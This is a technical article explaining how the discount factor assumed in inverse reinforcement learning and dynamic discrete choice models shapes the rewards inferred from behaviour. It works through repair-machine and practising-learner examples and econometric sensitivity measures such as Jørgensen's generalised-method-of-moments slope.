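# The assumed discount factor in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether sensitivity analysis can show its effect on inferred values

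## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and why does it need a discount factor?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a driver, a doctor, an animal or a robot. An analyst records the agent's choices, adds a model of how goals lead to choices, and computes a reward function, which scores every action in every situation the agent can meet. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. Economists had by then been working on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, for over a decade.

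It is tempting to read an inferred reward function as a list of what the agent values, and much of the interest in IRL comes from that reading. But most choices have consequences that arrive later, so nobody can get from choices to rewards without some view of how much the agent cares about later. The discount factor puts that view into a single number between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. Analysts seldom measure it. They pick a value, hold it fixed and estimate the reward around it. (Economics papers usually write β for the discount factor. The symbol here is always γ.)

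### A machine that wears out

An example from Liu and Lin (2026), *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, illustrates the definitions. A firm owns a machine that starts each period in one of two states, good or worn. The firm can take one of two actions, which are to keep the machine running as it is or to repair it. The transition probabilities give the chance of each state next period, depending on the current state and the action. Without a repair, a good machine has a 25% chance of being worn next period, and a worn machine has a 75% chance. A repair lowers each of those chances by 20 percentage points.

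We can add invented rewards in which a good machine earns the firm 1 per period, a worn one earns 0, and each repair costs 1. The net reward is therefore 1 for keeping a good machine, 0 for repairing a good machine or keeping a worn one, and −1 for repairing a worn one.

The firm's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each state. What the firm tries to make large is its expected discounted return:

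r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward next period, and so on. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten periods away counts for about 35% of its face value. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and this is why people speak loosely of γ as a planning horizon. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for decisions over time.

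In the inverse problem, the analyst sees how often the firm repairs in each condition, knows or can estimate the transition probabilities, and must infer the rewards. This requires a discount factor because all the benefits of a repair come in later periods. If the firm seldom repairs, repairs may be expensive, or the firm may care little about next year.

The same confusion can arise with people. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive-care physicians who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. They interpret aggressive weaning as a sign of a small discount factor because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's state. If two physicians had the same goals but different horizons, an analyst who assumed the same discount factor for both would probably attribute the difference in their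 behavior to their reward functions.

### Two uses, with different standards

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the analyst wants it for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between imitation and learning preferences. In imitation, the inferred reward is a tool for building a machine that behaves like the demonstrator, so it need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as the machine imitates them well. When the purpose is to learn preferences, the reward itself is the goal and has to capture the agent's intentions as faithfully as possible.

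Google Maps is a large example of inverse reinforcement learning used for engineering. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts that engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. That figure measures how good the routes are, so it would hold even if the function were wrong about why people drive the way they do.

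A wrong discount factor can improve imitation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when demonstrations are scarce, learning with a γ below the expert's true one often yields a policy closer to the expert's. They attribute this to overfitting, since a larger γ allows a richer set of possible policies, which is easier to fit badly with little data. A smaller γ introduces a different error because the learner plans over too short a horizon, so an intermediate value usually works best. Tuning γ this way is sensible for imitation, but it does not justify reading the resulting reward as the expert's values, because the analyst chose γ for performance.

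Economists mostly want to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car taxes, which had varied so little that past data could not show directly how drivers would respond to a cut. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted, then simulated tax rates that Denmark had never tried. These predictions depend on the inferred preferences being right, at least in the respects that matter for the new tax.

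### The soft Bellman equation

With the rewards above and γ = 0.9, a firm that always took the best action would never repair, because a repair costs 1 now and brings in only about 0.33 of discounted future earnings. In real records, different managers facing the same machine do different things, and a model that allows only the best action assigns such records a probability of zero.

The usual remedy is to make better actions more probable without making them certain. With the scale of the noise set to 1, three equations define the model:

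Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and p the transition probability. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth approximation that exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third line is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit.

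V appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Repeatedly substituting the result back in leads to that solution from any starting guess. For the machine, V is 10.03 in good condition and 8.21 when worn, a gap of 1.82. A repair cuts the chance of wear by 0.20, so its future benefit is 0.9 × 0.20 × 1.82, or 0.33, against a cost of 1. The net disadvantage of 0.67 gives odds of repair of exp(−0.67), so the firm repairs in about 34% of periods. This rate is the same in both conditions because a repair has the same cost and benefit in each. If the firm ignored the future (γ = 0), it would repair in 27% of periods.

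The noise scale can be set to 1 without loss of generality. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices cannot separate the size of the rewards from the size of the noise, because doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. Setting the scale to 1 fixes the unit of reward, so that a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of an action by about 2.7 when the choice does not affect later rewards.

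### One model from two literatures

Two groups of researchers arrived at these equations by different roads.

Machine learning arrived at the softmax rule through maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed around 2010. The analyst chooses features of behaviour to track, such as periods spent with a good machine and the number of repairs, and adds them up along the observed record, discounting by γ. Many policies would give the same totals, so the analyst picks the one whose actions are as random as possible given the state, in order to assume no more structure than the record requires. Solving this constrained problem produces one multiplier for each feature, which is that feature's reward weight. The resulting policy is the softmax rule, with values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The discount factor γ therefore enters both the summary of the data and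 the model.

In dynamic discrete choice models, the agent does not randomise. Each period, every action carries an extra payoff that the agent sees and the analyst does not, perhaps because a mechanic is free that week or a big order is due. The agent takes the action with the largest sum of Q and extra payoff. John Rust used this set-up in 1987 to study how Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. If the hidden payoffs are independent draws from the extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which has a bell-like curve, a simple formula gives their average effect.

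Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide. In a single state with a list of Q values x, an agent who maximises average x plus the entropy (the randomness) of its own choice chooses with softmax probabilities and achieves log Σ exp x. An agent who picks the largest of x plus Gumbel shocks with mean zero also expects to get log Σ exp x, and from outside appears to choose with the same softmax probabilities. Both agents therefore have the same value in every state given the same future, so they satisfy the same soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. This means the same reward and the same γ produce the same policy and the same distribution of records, and we could not tell which kind of agent produced the records from any amount of data on states and actions.

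The two versions still mean different things. Rawat and Rust interpret the entropy term in the economic version as the average of the parts of the reward that only the agent can see. In the machine-learning version, the agent likes randomising for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people do. Skalse and Abate suggest a more sympathetic interpretation based on limited rationality, in which people who make mistakes value plans that tolerate them. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes. The choice of interpretation matters when inferred rewards are treated as values. In the economic interpretation, the inferred reward covers only the visible part of what the agent cares about and the noise consists of further preferences, whereas noise that is error contains no preferences.

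Some IRL methods fall outside this family. Ng and Russell's original version assumed perfectly optimal behaviour. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax rule to values from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent makes mistakes in its current choice but plans as though all its later choices will be optimal.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the analyst had unlimited data and knew the policy exactly, they could not single out one reward function without further assumptions. This is called the identification problem.

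Rawat and Rust explain why by counting. In the machine example, the policy consists of two numbers, the repair probability in each condition. It depends on four rewards, four transition probabilities and one discount factor, γ, which makes nine numbers in all. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities from records of the machine's condition, assuming that the firm's beliefs about wear match the facts. That leaves five unknowns to infer from two numbers. Assuming a value for γ leaves the four rewards, which is still two unknowns too many, or one for each state.

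Those two spare numbers come from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted rewards are summed over a whole history, each step's γΦ(next state) cancels the following step's −Φ(current state), leaving only −Φ(starting state). The agent's actions can't change that term, so its behaviour stays the same. The terms cancel only if the γ in the shaping term is the agent's own discount factor. Kang gives the full result, which goes back to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. With the transition probabilities and γ held fixed, two rewards over states and actions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

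The ambiguity can be large. The table shows three reward functions for the machine at γ = 0.9. The second is a shaped version of the first, with Φ equal to 0 for a good machine and −5.56 for a worn one. The third is the logarithm of the choice probabilities.

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 1 | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Good, repair | 0 | −0.25 | −1.09 |
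| Worn, keep | 0 | 1.81 | −0.41 |
| Worn, repair | −1 | 1.81 | −1.09 |
| Chance of repair, either state | 34% | 34% | 34% |

In the first column, the firm prefers a machine in good condition and pays for repairs. In the second, repairs are free, but the firm prefers a worn machine and so holds back from repairs. The third column fits perfectly because it only restates the behaviour, and Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator.

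To choose one reward from such a set the analyst imposes a normalisation, an extra restriction that only one member satisfies. The commonest is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst takes as known in every state. Suppose the firm's accounts show that keeping the machine earns 1 when it is good and 0 when it is worn. That uses up the two spare numbers, and the cost of a repair follows in two steps. First, the softmax rule applied to the anchor action gives

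V(s) = r(s, keep) − log π(keep | s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, keep) V(s′)

which is a pair of linear equations for the two values of V. Second, the reward for repairing is whatever makes the observed repair rate come out right:

r(s, repair) = log π(repair | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, repair) V(s′)

At γ = 0.9 this returns 0 for a good machine and −1 for a worn one, so a repair costs 1, which is correct. Many applications instead set the anchor's reward to zero in every state. Here that would give −0.67 for a repair whether the machine is good or worn. The fit would be just as perfect, so the anchor's reward has to be chosen from reliable knowledge of the problem.

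### Where the discount factor comes from

Both of those steps use a value of γ that was not inferred from the firm's behaviour. Liu and Lin show that choices that change over time, for example as a contract runs out, can sometimes identify γ, but if the choice probabilities stay constant, every discount factor is compatible with them.

Analysts therefore choose the discount factor themselves. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, reports that economists usually take it from related papers, base it on a relevant rate of return, or simply pick a number above 0.9. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give 0.95 as a typical choice and note that such choices often lack economic justification. Yao and colleagues report that IRL researchers often set the discount factor from domain knowledge and then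 learn the reward with that value fixed.

Interest rates give some basis for choosing the discount factor γ. If money grows at 5% a year, a reward one year away is worth 1/1.05 of a reward today, so γ is about 0.95 for yearly steps. With monthly steps, the same interest rate implies 0.996. An analyst who carries 0.95 over from an annual model to a monthly one has assumed that a reward a year away is worth only 54% of one today. People also may not discount at the market rate. Lau cites a study of consumer goods whose estimated discount factors run from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter, a range that is hard to reconcile with a single conventional value.

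Computing time also favors a lower discount factor. When a program solves the soft Bellman equation by repeated substitution, each round multiplies the remaining error by γ. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99, and an estimation may have to solve the equation again for every reward function it tries. Faster methods exist, but they require a lot of computation when there are many states. Xu and colleagues note that a few IRL methods shorten the horizon solely to reduce computing time. According to Lau, estimating a full economic model once can take days or weeks, so researchers who test other discount factors tend to try only a handful.

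Abbring and Daljord state that for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one set of normalised rewards reproduces the observed choices. A wrong discount factor therefore never produces a poor fit that would alert the researcher.

Suppose two analysts study the same firm. Both know that it repairs 34% of the time in either condition, and they use the same transition probabilities and take the accounts as their anchor. The first assumes γ = 0.9 and concludes that a repair costs the firm 1, the same amount a good machine earns in a period. The second assumes γ = 0.5. More generally, let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards inferred from the same policy π, transition probabilities p and normalisation, but at two assumed discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Both rewards reproduce π exactly. How far apart are they, and which conclusions about what the agent values hold under one but fail under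 the other?

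## Does the inferred reward change when the assumed discount factor changes?

The inferred reward changes with the assumed discount factor. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that a repair costs the firm 1, while one who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a cost of about 0.81. Both infer from the same odds of repair that a repair has a net disadvantage of 0.673. The future benefit of a repair falls from 0.327 at γ = 0.9 to 0.133 at γ = 0.5, so a smaller cost explains the same odds.

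Some conclusions hold whatever γ is assumed. The inferred repair cost is positive at every γ, from 0.67 at γ = 0 to about 1.07 as γ approaches 1. But the conclusion that a repair costs less than a good machine earns in a period holds only for γ below 0.9. In other problems, even the sign of an inferred reward depends on γ.

### Solving for the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a theorem that makes the dependence explicit. Take a known policy, known transition probabilities and any γ below 1. The analyst can then pick any function V of the states, and exactly one reward makes V the value function and the observed policy the agent's best one:

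r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The normalisation determines V by giving the anchor action, labelled 0, a reward of zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues consider this reasonable when the anchor is an outside option, such as doing nothing. All other rewards then measure how much the agent likes an action compared with the anchor.

The algebra is shorter for all states at once. Let V, r and log π be columns with one entry per state, and let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, so that PₐV lists the expected value of the next state. Setting the anchor's reward to zero gives V − γP₀V = −log π₀, and therefore

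V = −(I − γP₀)⁻¹ log π₀

rₐ = log πₐ + V − γPₐV

where I is the identity matrix. The term −log π₀ equals V(s) − Q(s, 0), which is how much better off the agent is with a free choice in a state than if it had to take the anchor action there. It is large where the agent seldom picks the anchor. Kang points out that the equation for V has the form of a Bellman equation in which −log π₀ plays the part of the reward and the agent takes the anchor action every time.

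Everything on the right-hand side comes from the record except γ. Subtracting the anchor's equation from that of action a shows what γ does:

log(πₐ/π₀) = rₐ + γ(Pₐ − P₀)V

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over the anchor, which the record fixes. The right side is the immediate reward of a plus the discounted future benefit of a over the anchor. Since the sum must equal the observed log-odds, any change in the future benefit from a new γ changes the inferred reward by the same amount in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues call separating the immediate reward from the future benefit the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

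### A learner who practises

Suppose a learner is either unskilled or skilled, and spends each session practising or resting. Practising always makes the learner skilled in the next session, and resting always makes the learner unskilled. An observer finds that the learner practises 80% of the time when unskilled and 96% when skilled. Resting is the anchor, with a reward of 0.

The learner rests with probability 0.2 when unskilled and 0.04 when skilled, so −log π₀ is ln 5 in the first state and ln 25, or 2 ln 5, in the second. Resting leads to the unskilled state from both, which gives

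V(unskilled) = ln 5 + γV(unskilled)

V(skilled) = 2 ln 5 + γV(unskilled)

The first equation gives V(unskilled) = ln 5/(1 − γ), which is about 16 at γ = 0.9 and 161 at γ = 0.99. Only the gap between the two values affects the choice, however, and subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap is ln 5, about 1.609, at every γ. Practising instead of resting therefore brings a future benefit of γ ln 5 in either state. The odds of practising are 0.8/0.2 = 4 when unskilled and 0.96/0.04 = 24 when skilled, so the inferred rewards are

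r(unskilled, practise) = ln 4 − γ ln 5

r(skilled, practise) = ln 24 − γ ln 5

| Assumed γ | Future benefit of practising | Inferred reward of practising, unskilled | Inferred reward of practising, skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 3.178 |
| 0.8 | 1.288 | 0.099 | 1.891 |
| 0.9 | 1.448 | −0.062 | 1.730 |
| 0.95 | 1.529 | −0.143 | 1.649 |
| 0.99 | 1.593 | −0.207 | 1.585 |

The inferred reward of practising while unskilled changes sign at γ = ln 4/ln 5, about 0.861, which is the conclusion's breakdown point. An analyst who assumes a lower γ will infer that an unskilled learner likes practising more than resting, while one who assumes a higher γ will infer that the learner dislikes practising and does it for the sake of later sessions. A γ of 0.861 corresponds to an interest rate of about 16% per session, so an analyst who adopts the conventional 0.95 will report a dislike of practice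 without having seen any evidence of one.

Other statements about the learner don't depend on γ. The reward for practising is higher in the skilled state by ln 6 (about 1.79) at every γ, because practising has the same future benefit in both states, which cancels in the comparison. The skilled learner also prefers practising to resting at every γ, since the reward for practising in that state never falls below ln 24 − ln 5 (about 1.57).

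A change of sign can also exaggerate how much has changed. Suppose the learner reaches a final session, after which skill is of no use. Only the immediate reward then counts, and the softmax rule converts each analyst's inferred reward for the unskilled state into a probability of practising. The analyst who assumed γ = 0 predicts that the unskilled learner will still practise 80% of the time, while the analysts who assumed 0.8 and 0.99 predict 52% and 45%. The 0.8 and 0.99 analysts disagree about whether the learner likes practice, yet their predictions differ by only 7 percentage points. The 0 and 0.8 analysts agree about the sign, but their predictions differ by 28 points. A small change can reverse the sign of a reward near zero, so the sign alone is an unreliable summary of such a reward.

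### Why the fit cannot decide

Every row of the table reproduces the learner's behaviour exactly, just as every assumed γ did for the firm. More sessions would make the estimates of ln 4, ln 24 and ln 5 more precise, but would not help distinguish between the rows.

A reward that fits the behaviour perfectly at one discount factor may not fit it at another. If a planner uses the rewards inferred at γ = 0.9 but plans with γ = 0.5, it practises about 66% of the time when unskilled and 92% when skilled, instead of 80% and 96%. Anyone who publishes an inferred reward therefore needs to publish the γ used to infer it.

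A method that leaves out γ can still implicitly assume a value for it. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one who ignores the future. These methods make the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards, which they interpret as choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. An analyst who applied that rule to the learner would get the result in the γ = 0 row and report that the learner strongly likes practice.

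### How fast the reward moves

The derivative of the inferred reward with respect to γ gives the speed of the change. Raising γ has two effects on the future benefit γ(Pₐ − P₀)V. It gives more weight to the value of the next state, and it changes V itself, because V also contains discounted future terms. Differentiating the formula for V gives

dV/dγ = (I − γP₀)⁻¹P₀V

and putting the two effects together gives

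drₐ/dγ = −(Pₐ − P₀)(I − γP₀)⁻¹V

Lau derives the same slope, with the terms arranged differently. One subscript in the printed proposition is wrong but is correct in the proof. The slope is the simplest case of local sensitivity, which econometricians compute for many kinds of estimates and fixed parameters.

We can see what drives the slope by writing the inverse matrix as a sum, I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …, which turns the inferred reward into a power series in γ:

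rₐ = log(πₐ/π₀) − γd₁ − γ²d₂ − γ³d₃ − …

with dₖ = (Pₐ − P₀)P₀ᵏ⁻¹(−log π₀)

Each dₖ compares two plans. In the first, the agent takes action a now and the anchor action at every later step. In the second, it takes the anchor action at every step. The two plans may lead to different states k steps from now, and dₖ is the resulting difference in the average of −log π₀, the value of being free to choose an action. If the anchor action has a known nonzero reward r₀, then r₀ − log π₀ replaces −log π₀ in dₖ, and r₀ is added to the right-hand side of the series.

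The slope is then

drₐ/dγ = −(d₁ + 2γd₂ + 3γ²d₃ + …)

For the learner, d₁ is ln 5 and all later terms are zero. The later terms are zero because one rest makes the learner unskilled whatever came before, so the plans lead to the same state two sessions from now. The inferred reward therefore changes linearly with γ, with a slope of −ln 5, or about −1.609.

The machine keeps a longer trace of what the firm does. A repair raises the chance of a good machine next period by 20 percentage points, and half of any such advantage remains after each further period without a repair. The terms are therefore 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, and they make the inferred cost of a repair

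0.673 + 0.2γ/(1 − 0.5γ)

This curve gets steeper as γ rises. Its slope is 0.2 at γ = 0 and 0.66 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.8 at γ = 1, so a small error in γ has more than three times the effect at 0.9 as at 0.

Lau proves that every inferred reward is linear in γ whenever taking the anchor action once removes the difference between the two plans. This condition covers actions that reset the state, such as resting in this example or replacing the engine in Rust's study of bus maintenance.

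The direction of the change is also easy to find in these cases. If the agent chooses the resetting action least often in the state it resets to, the inferred rewards of the other actions rise or stay level as γ increases. If it chooses the resetting action most often there, they fall or stay level. The learner rests most often when unskilled, and resting leads back to that state, so the inferred reward of practising falls as γ increases.

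The bus manager shows the opposite. He replaces engines least often when they are new. Keeping an old engine leaves him worse off in later periods than replacing it would, so the more he cares about those periods, the larger the immediate reward for keeping it must be to explain his choice.

### When the discount factor matters little, and when it matters a great deal

The discount factor does not affect the comparison between two actions that have the same future consequences. Suppose the learner could practise either scales or pieces, and both led to the skilled state. The difference between their rewards would be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, whatever γ the analyst assumed. A similar result holds when a route planner compares two equally long roads to the same junction, provided that the choice of road affects nothing beyond the junction.

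γ also doesn't matter when actions lead to different states but the difference is worth nothing to the agent. If the learner practised 80% of the time in both states, −log π₀ would be ln 5 in both, every dₖ would be zero, and the inferred reward of practising would be ln 4 at every γ. Abbring and Daljord describe the same situation from the agent's side, as a shift in what the agent expects next that leaves the decision problem unchanged. This result requires the anchor to have the same reward in every state. The firm also repairs at the same rate in both conditions, but γ affects its inferred costs because its accounts show that a good machine earns more than a worn one.

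The effect is strong when consequences are distant or lasting and γ is near 1. Suppose an action's only consequence is a benefit of one unit, k steps later. The discounted value of that benefit is γᵏ. If the analyst raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99, the action's inferred reward falls by 0.09 when k is 1, by 0.56 when k is 10 and by 0.60 when k is 50. When k is 50, an analyst who uses 0.9 counts the benefit at only about 0.5% of its size, and so attributes nearly all of the agent's willingness to act to immediate reward.

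The value of a permanent consequence is even more sensitive to γ. If action a brings an advantage d in every later period, the future benefit is dγ/(1 − γ), which is 9d at γ = 0.9 and 99d at γ = 0.99. This benefit changes with γ at a rate of d/(1 − γ)², which is 100d at γ = 0.9 and 10,000d at γ = 0.99.

Most consequences fade over time, and how long they last matters as much as γ does. Suppose the machine wears and recovers more slowly. A good machine now has a 2.5% chance of being worn next period, a worn machine has a 97.5% chance, and a repair lowers each chance by 2 percentage points. The accounts and the observed repair rate do not change. The table compares the future benefit of a repair in the two versions.

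| Machine | Share of an advantage that remains after each period | Future benefit at γ = 0.9 | Future benefit at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.327 | 0.392 |
| Slow | 95% | 0.124 | 0.333 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the benefit by a fifth for the original machine and nearly triples it for the slow one. Two analysts using these two values would infer similar repair costs for the original machine, 1.00 and 1.06, but 0.80 and 1.01 for the slow one.

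The inferred reward can change direction as the assumed discount factor γ rises, because the terms dₖ can have different signs. This happens, for example, when an action makes the next few periods worse and the later ones better. Abbring and Daljord give a numerical example with three states and two actions, in which the second action is the anchor, with a reward of zero. They compare the inferred reward of the first action in states 1 and 2. At γ = 0, it is 0.04 higher in state 1. The difference falls to zero at γ = 0.34, stays negative until γ = 0.95, and is positive again above that. An analyst who tried only 0.3 and 0.97 would conclude both times that the agent likes the first action more in state 1, and would miss the wide range in between where the conclusion is reversed. Checking two end points is safe only if the reward is known to move in one direction, which is why Lau looks for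 conditions that guarantee it.

The effect can be strong in real data. In Lau's estimates for the bus engines, raising the assumed γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 raises the estimated cost of replacing an engine from 7.98 to 10.21 and lowers the estimated maintenance cost per unit of mileage from 0.012 to 0.002. Over that range, the slope of the replacement cost with respect to γ grows about thirtyfold, from 2.3 to 69.

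That growth is possible because the fitted policy changes with γ. Since replacing an engine resets the mileage, the inferred rewards would be straight lines in γ if the policy were fixed. But Lau's model describes the reward of keeping an engine with only two numbers, a replacement cost and a maintenance cost that grows in proportion to mileage. Two numbers can't reproduce every policy, so the estimation finds the best fit, which changes with γ. The closed form is exact when the reward can take any value in each state. When the reward is restricted and the record is finite, the sensitivity also depends on how the estimation trades off one misfit against another.

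## How do econometricians measure sensitivity to a parameter they fixed?

The most direct way to see how an estimate depends on a fixed parameter is to change the parameter and estimate again. Economists do this sparingly because, as Lau notes, a single estimation can take days or weeks.

In *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, Jørgensen (2021) objects that re-estimating a model with other values of a fixed parameter takes computing time and lets the researcher decide which values to try, so a reader who believes in some other value learns little. The researcher also decides which parameters to vary. For example, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Jonathan Parker's 2002 study of household saving fixed several parameters, including the interest rate and the size of shocks to people's incomes. They re-estimated with smaller income shocks, and the results hardly changed. They did not vary the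 interest rate, which Jørgensen later found to matter more than any other parameter they had fixed.

An alternative that takes less computation is to report the local sensitivity, S, which is the slope of the estimate at the assumed value. Readers can then multiply S by whatever change in the assumed value they think is right to approximate the change in the estimate. We could get this slope for the inferred rewards in the previous section by differentiating their formula. Most estimates have no such formula because a computer finds them by search, so the slope has to come from the conditions the estimate satisfies when the search ends.

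### Where the measure came from

Magnus and Vasnev (2004), in *Local sensitivity and diagnostic tests*, worked out such a slope for maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They distinguish whether an assumption is true from whether it matters. In their example, a map of Europe that omits Sicily and swaps Corsica and Sardinia is wrong, but a traveller can still use it to get from Paris to Warsaw. They also show that, for several common kinds of error, a test of the assumption and the sensitivity to it are statistically independent in large samples, so testing an assumption doesn't show how much it matters.

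The learner in the previous section is an extreme case because the inferred reward depends on γ, but no test of the learner's behaviour could reveal a wrong γ.

Another approach, from Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Sample Statistics* (2015), measures how strongly different features of the data affect an estimate. If a researcher drew many samples from one population and recorded the estimate and a few statistics for each, such as average consumption at different ages, the sensitivity measure would be the coefficient from a regression of the estimates on the statistics. Researchers don't need to draw these samples, because the usual calculation of standard errors already contains the necessary pieces. A 2017 version, written with Isaiah Andrews, focuses on moments, the statistics that an estimator is designed to match. If a failed assumption shifts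 a moment by some amount, multiplying that amount by the sensitivity gives the resulting bias in the estimate.

Iskrev (2018), in *Calibration and the estimation of macroeconomic models*, applied the same idea to fixed parameters. He treats the estimated parameters (group 1) and the fixed ones (group 2) as if the data were informative about both. In large samples their joint uncertainty follows a normal distribution, and the sensitivity is

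S = Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹ = −I₁₁⁻¹I₁₂

Here Σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two groups and Σ₂₂ is the covariance matrix of the fixed group. The information matrix I measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. If two parameters have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, raising the fixed one by 1 raises the estimate of the other by 0.9. This change in the estimate offsets part of the loss of fit caused by moving the fixed parameter.

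Iskrev tried this on a model of the US economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which has 41 parameters, five of them fixed. When the assumed wage mark-up rose by one standard deviation, the estimate of how slowly wages adjust fell by 0.9 standard deviations. He could not compute the sensitivity to two of the other fixed parameters because their effects on the data are indistinguishable from those of two estimated parameters.

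Jørgensen sees this as a serious limitation. Analysts often borrow a parameter's value from another study because they cannot estimate it from their own data, and then the covariance Σ₁₂ is unavailable. This is often true of the discount factor in inverse reinforcement learning. The second form of Iskrev's formula can still be computed whenever the data determine the estimated parameters once the others are fixed, and it has the same structure as Magnus and Vasnev's slope.

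### Deriving the measure

Jørgensen's measure applies to the generalised method of moments, a framework that includes most common estimators. Let θ be the list of K estimated parameters and c the list of L fixed ones. (Jørgensen writes γ for the fixed parameters, but here γ is always the discount factor.) The estimator compares J features of the data with the model's predictions and collects the gaps in a column g(θ; c). It then chooses the θ that minimises

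g′Wg

where g′ is g written as a row and W is a J × J matrix of weights that determines how much each gap counts.

The derivation uses two more matrices. G is the J × K matrix of derivatives ∂g/∂θ, showing how each gap responds to each estimated parameter. D is the J × L matrix of derivatives ∂g/∂c, showing how each gap responds to each fixed parameter with θ held constant.

At the minimum, no small change in θ can improve the fit, so the derivative of g′Wg with respect to θ is zero. Dropping a factor of 2, this first-order condition is

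G′Wg = 0

Now suppose the analyst changes c slightly and estimates again. The new estimate must satisfy the same condition. The implicit function theorem allows us to differentiate the condition with respect to c, treating θ as a function of c whose slope is the unknown S, as long as the matrix that we end up inverting has an inverse. The gaps change at the rate D directly and at the rate GS through the change in θ, which contributes G′W(GS + D). The matrix G can change too, and that contributes further terms multiplied by the remaining gaps g. Setting the total to zero and solving for S gives the full formula. With one estimated and one fixed parameter, it is

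S = −(G′WD + C_c′Wg) / (G′WG + C_θ′Wg)

where C_θ and C_c are the derivatives of G with respect to θ and c. With several parameters, the same steps give

S = −[G′WG + (g′W ⊗ I)C_θ]⁻¹ [G′WD + (g′W ⊗ I)C_c]

In this version, C_θ and C_c stack the derivatives of every entry of G. The matrix I is now the K × K identity, and the Kronecker product ⊗ matches the weighted gaps with the corresponding derivatives.

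If the gaps that remain after estimation are close to zero, the terms containing g nearly vanish. This leaves Jørgensen's approximation:

S ≈ −(G′WG)⁻¹G′WD

Changing a fixed parameter creates new gaps, given by D. The formula gives the change in θ that best closes them, which equals the coefficients from a weighted least-squares regression of D on G, with the sign reversed. Any part of D that no change in θ can offset makes the fit worse.

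The learner example can be used to check the formula. It has two gaps, one for the unskilled state and one for the skilled state. Each gap is the inferred reward for that state plus γ ln 5, minus the observed log-odds of practising there. G is therefore the identity matrix, and both entries of D are ln 5. The formula gives a slope of −ln 5 for both rewards, as before, whatever the weights.

The approximation takes little computation because an analyst who has computed standard errors already has G and W. The analyst can find D, the only missing term, by evaluating the model with each fixed parameter slightly above and below its assumed value. That takes two evaluations per fixed parameter and no new search. Lau later extended the approach to estimators that treat the Bellman equation as an explicit constraint.

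### When the shortcut is accurate

The approximation is exact when the model reproduces every moment, as it can when there are as many moments as estimated parameters. It is also exact when the gaps are linear in the parameters, because G is then constant. With more moments than parameters, some gaps usually remain, but they should be small if the model is correct and the sample is large.

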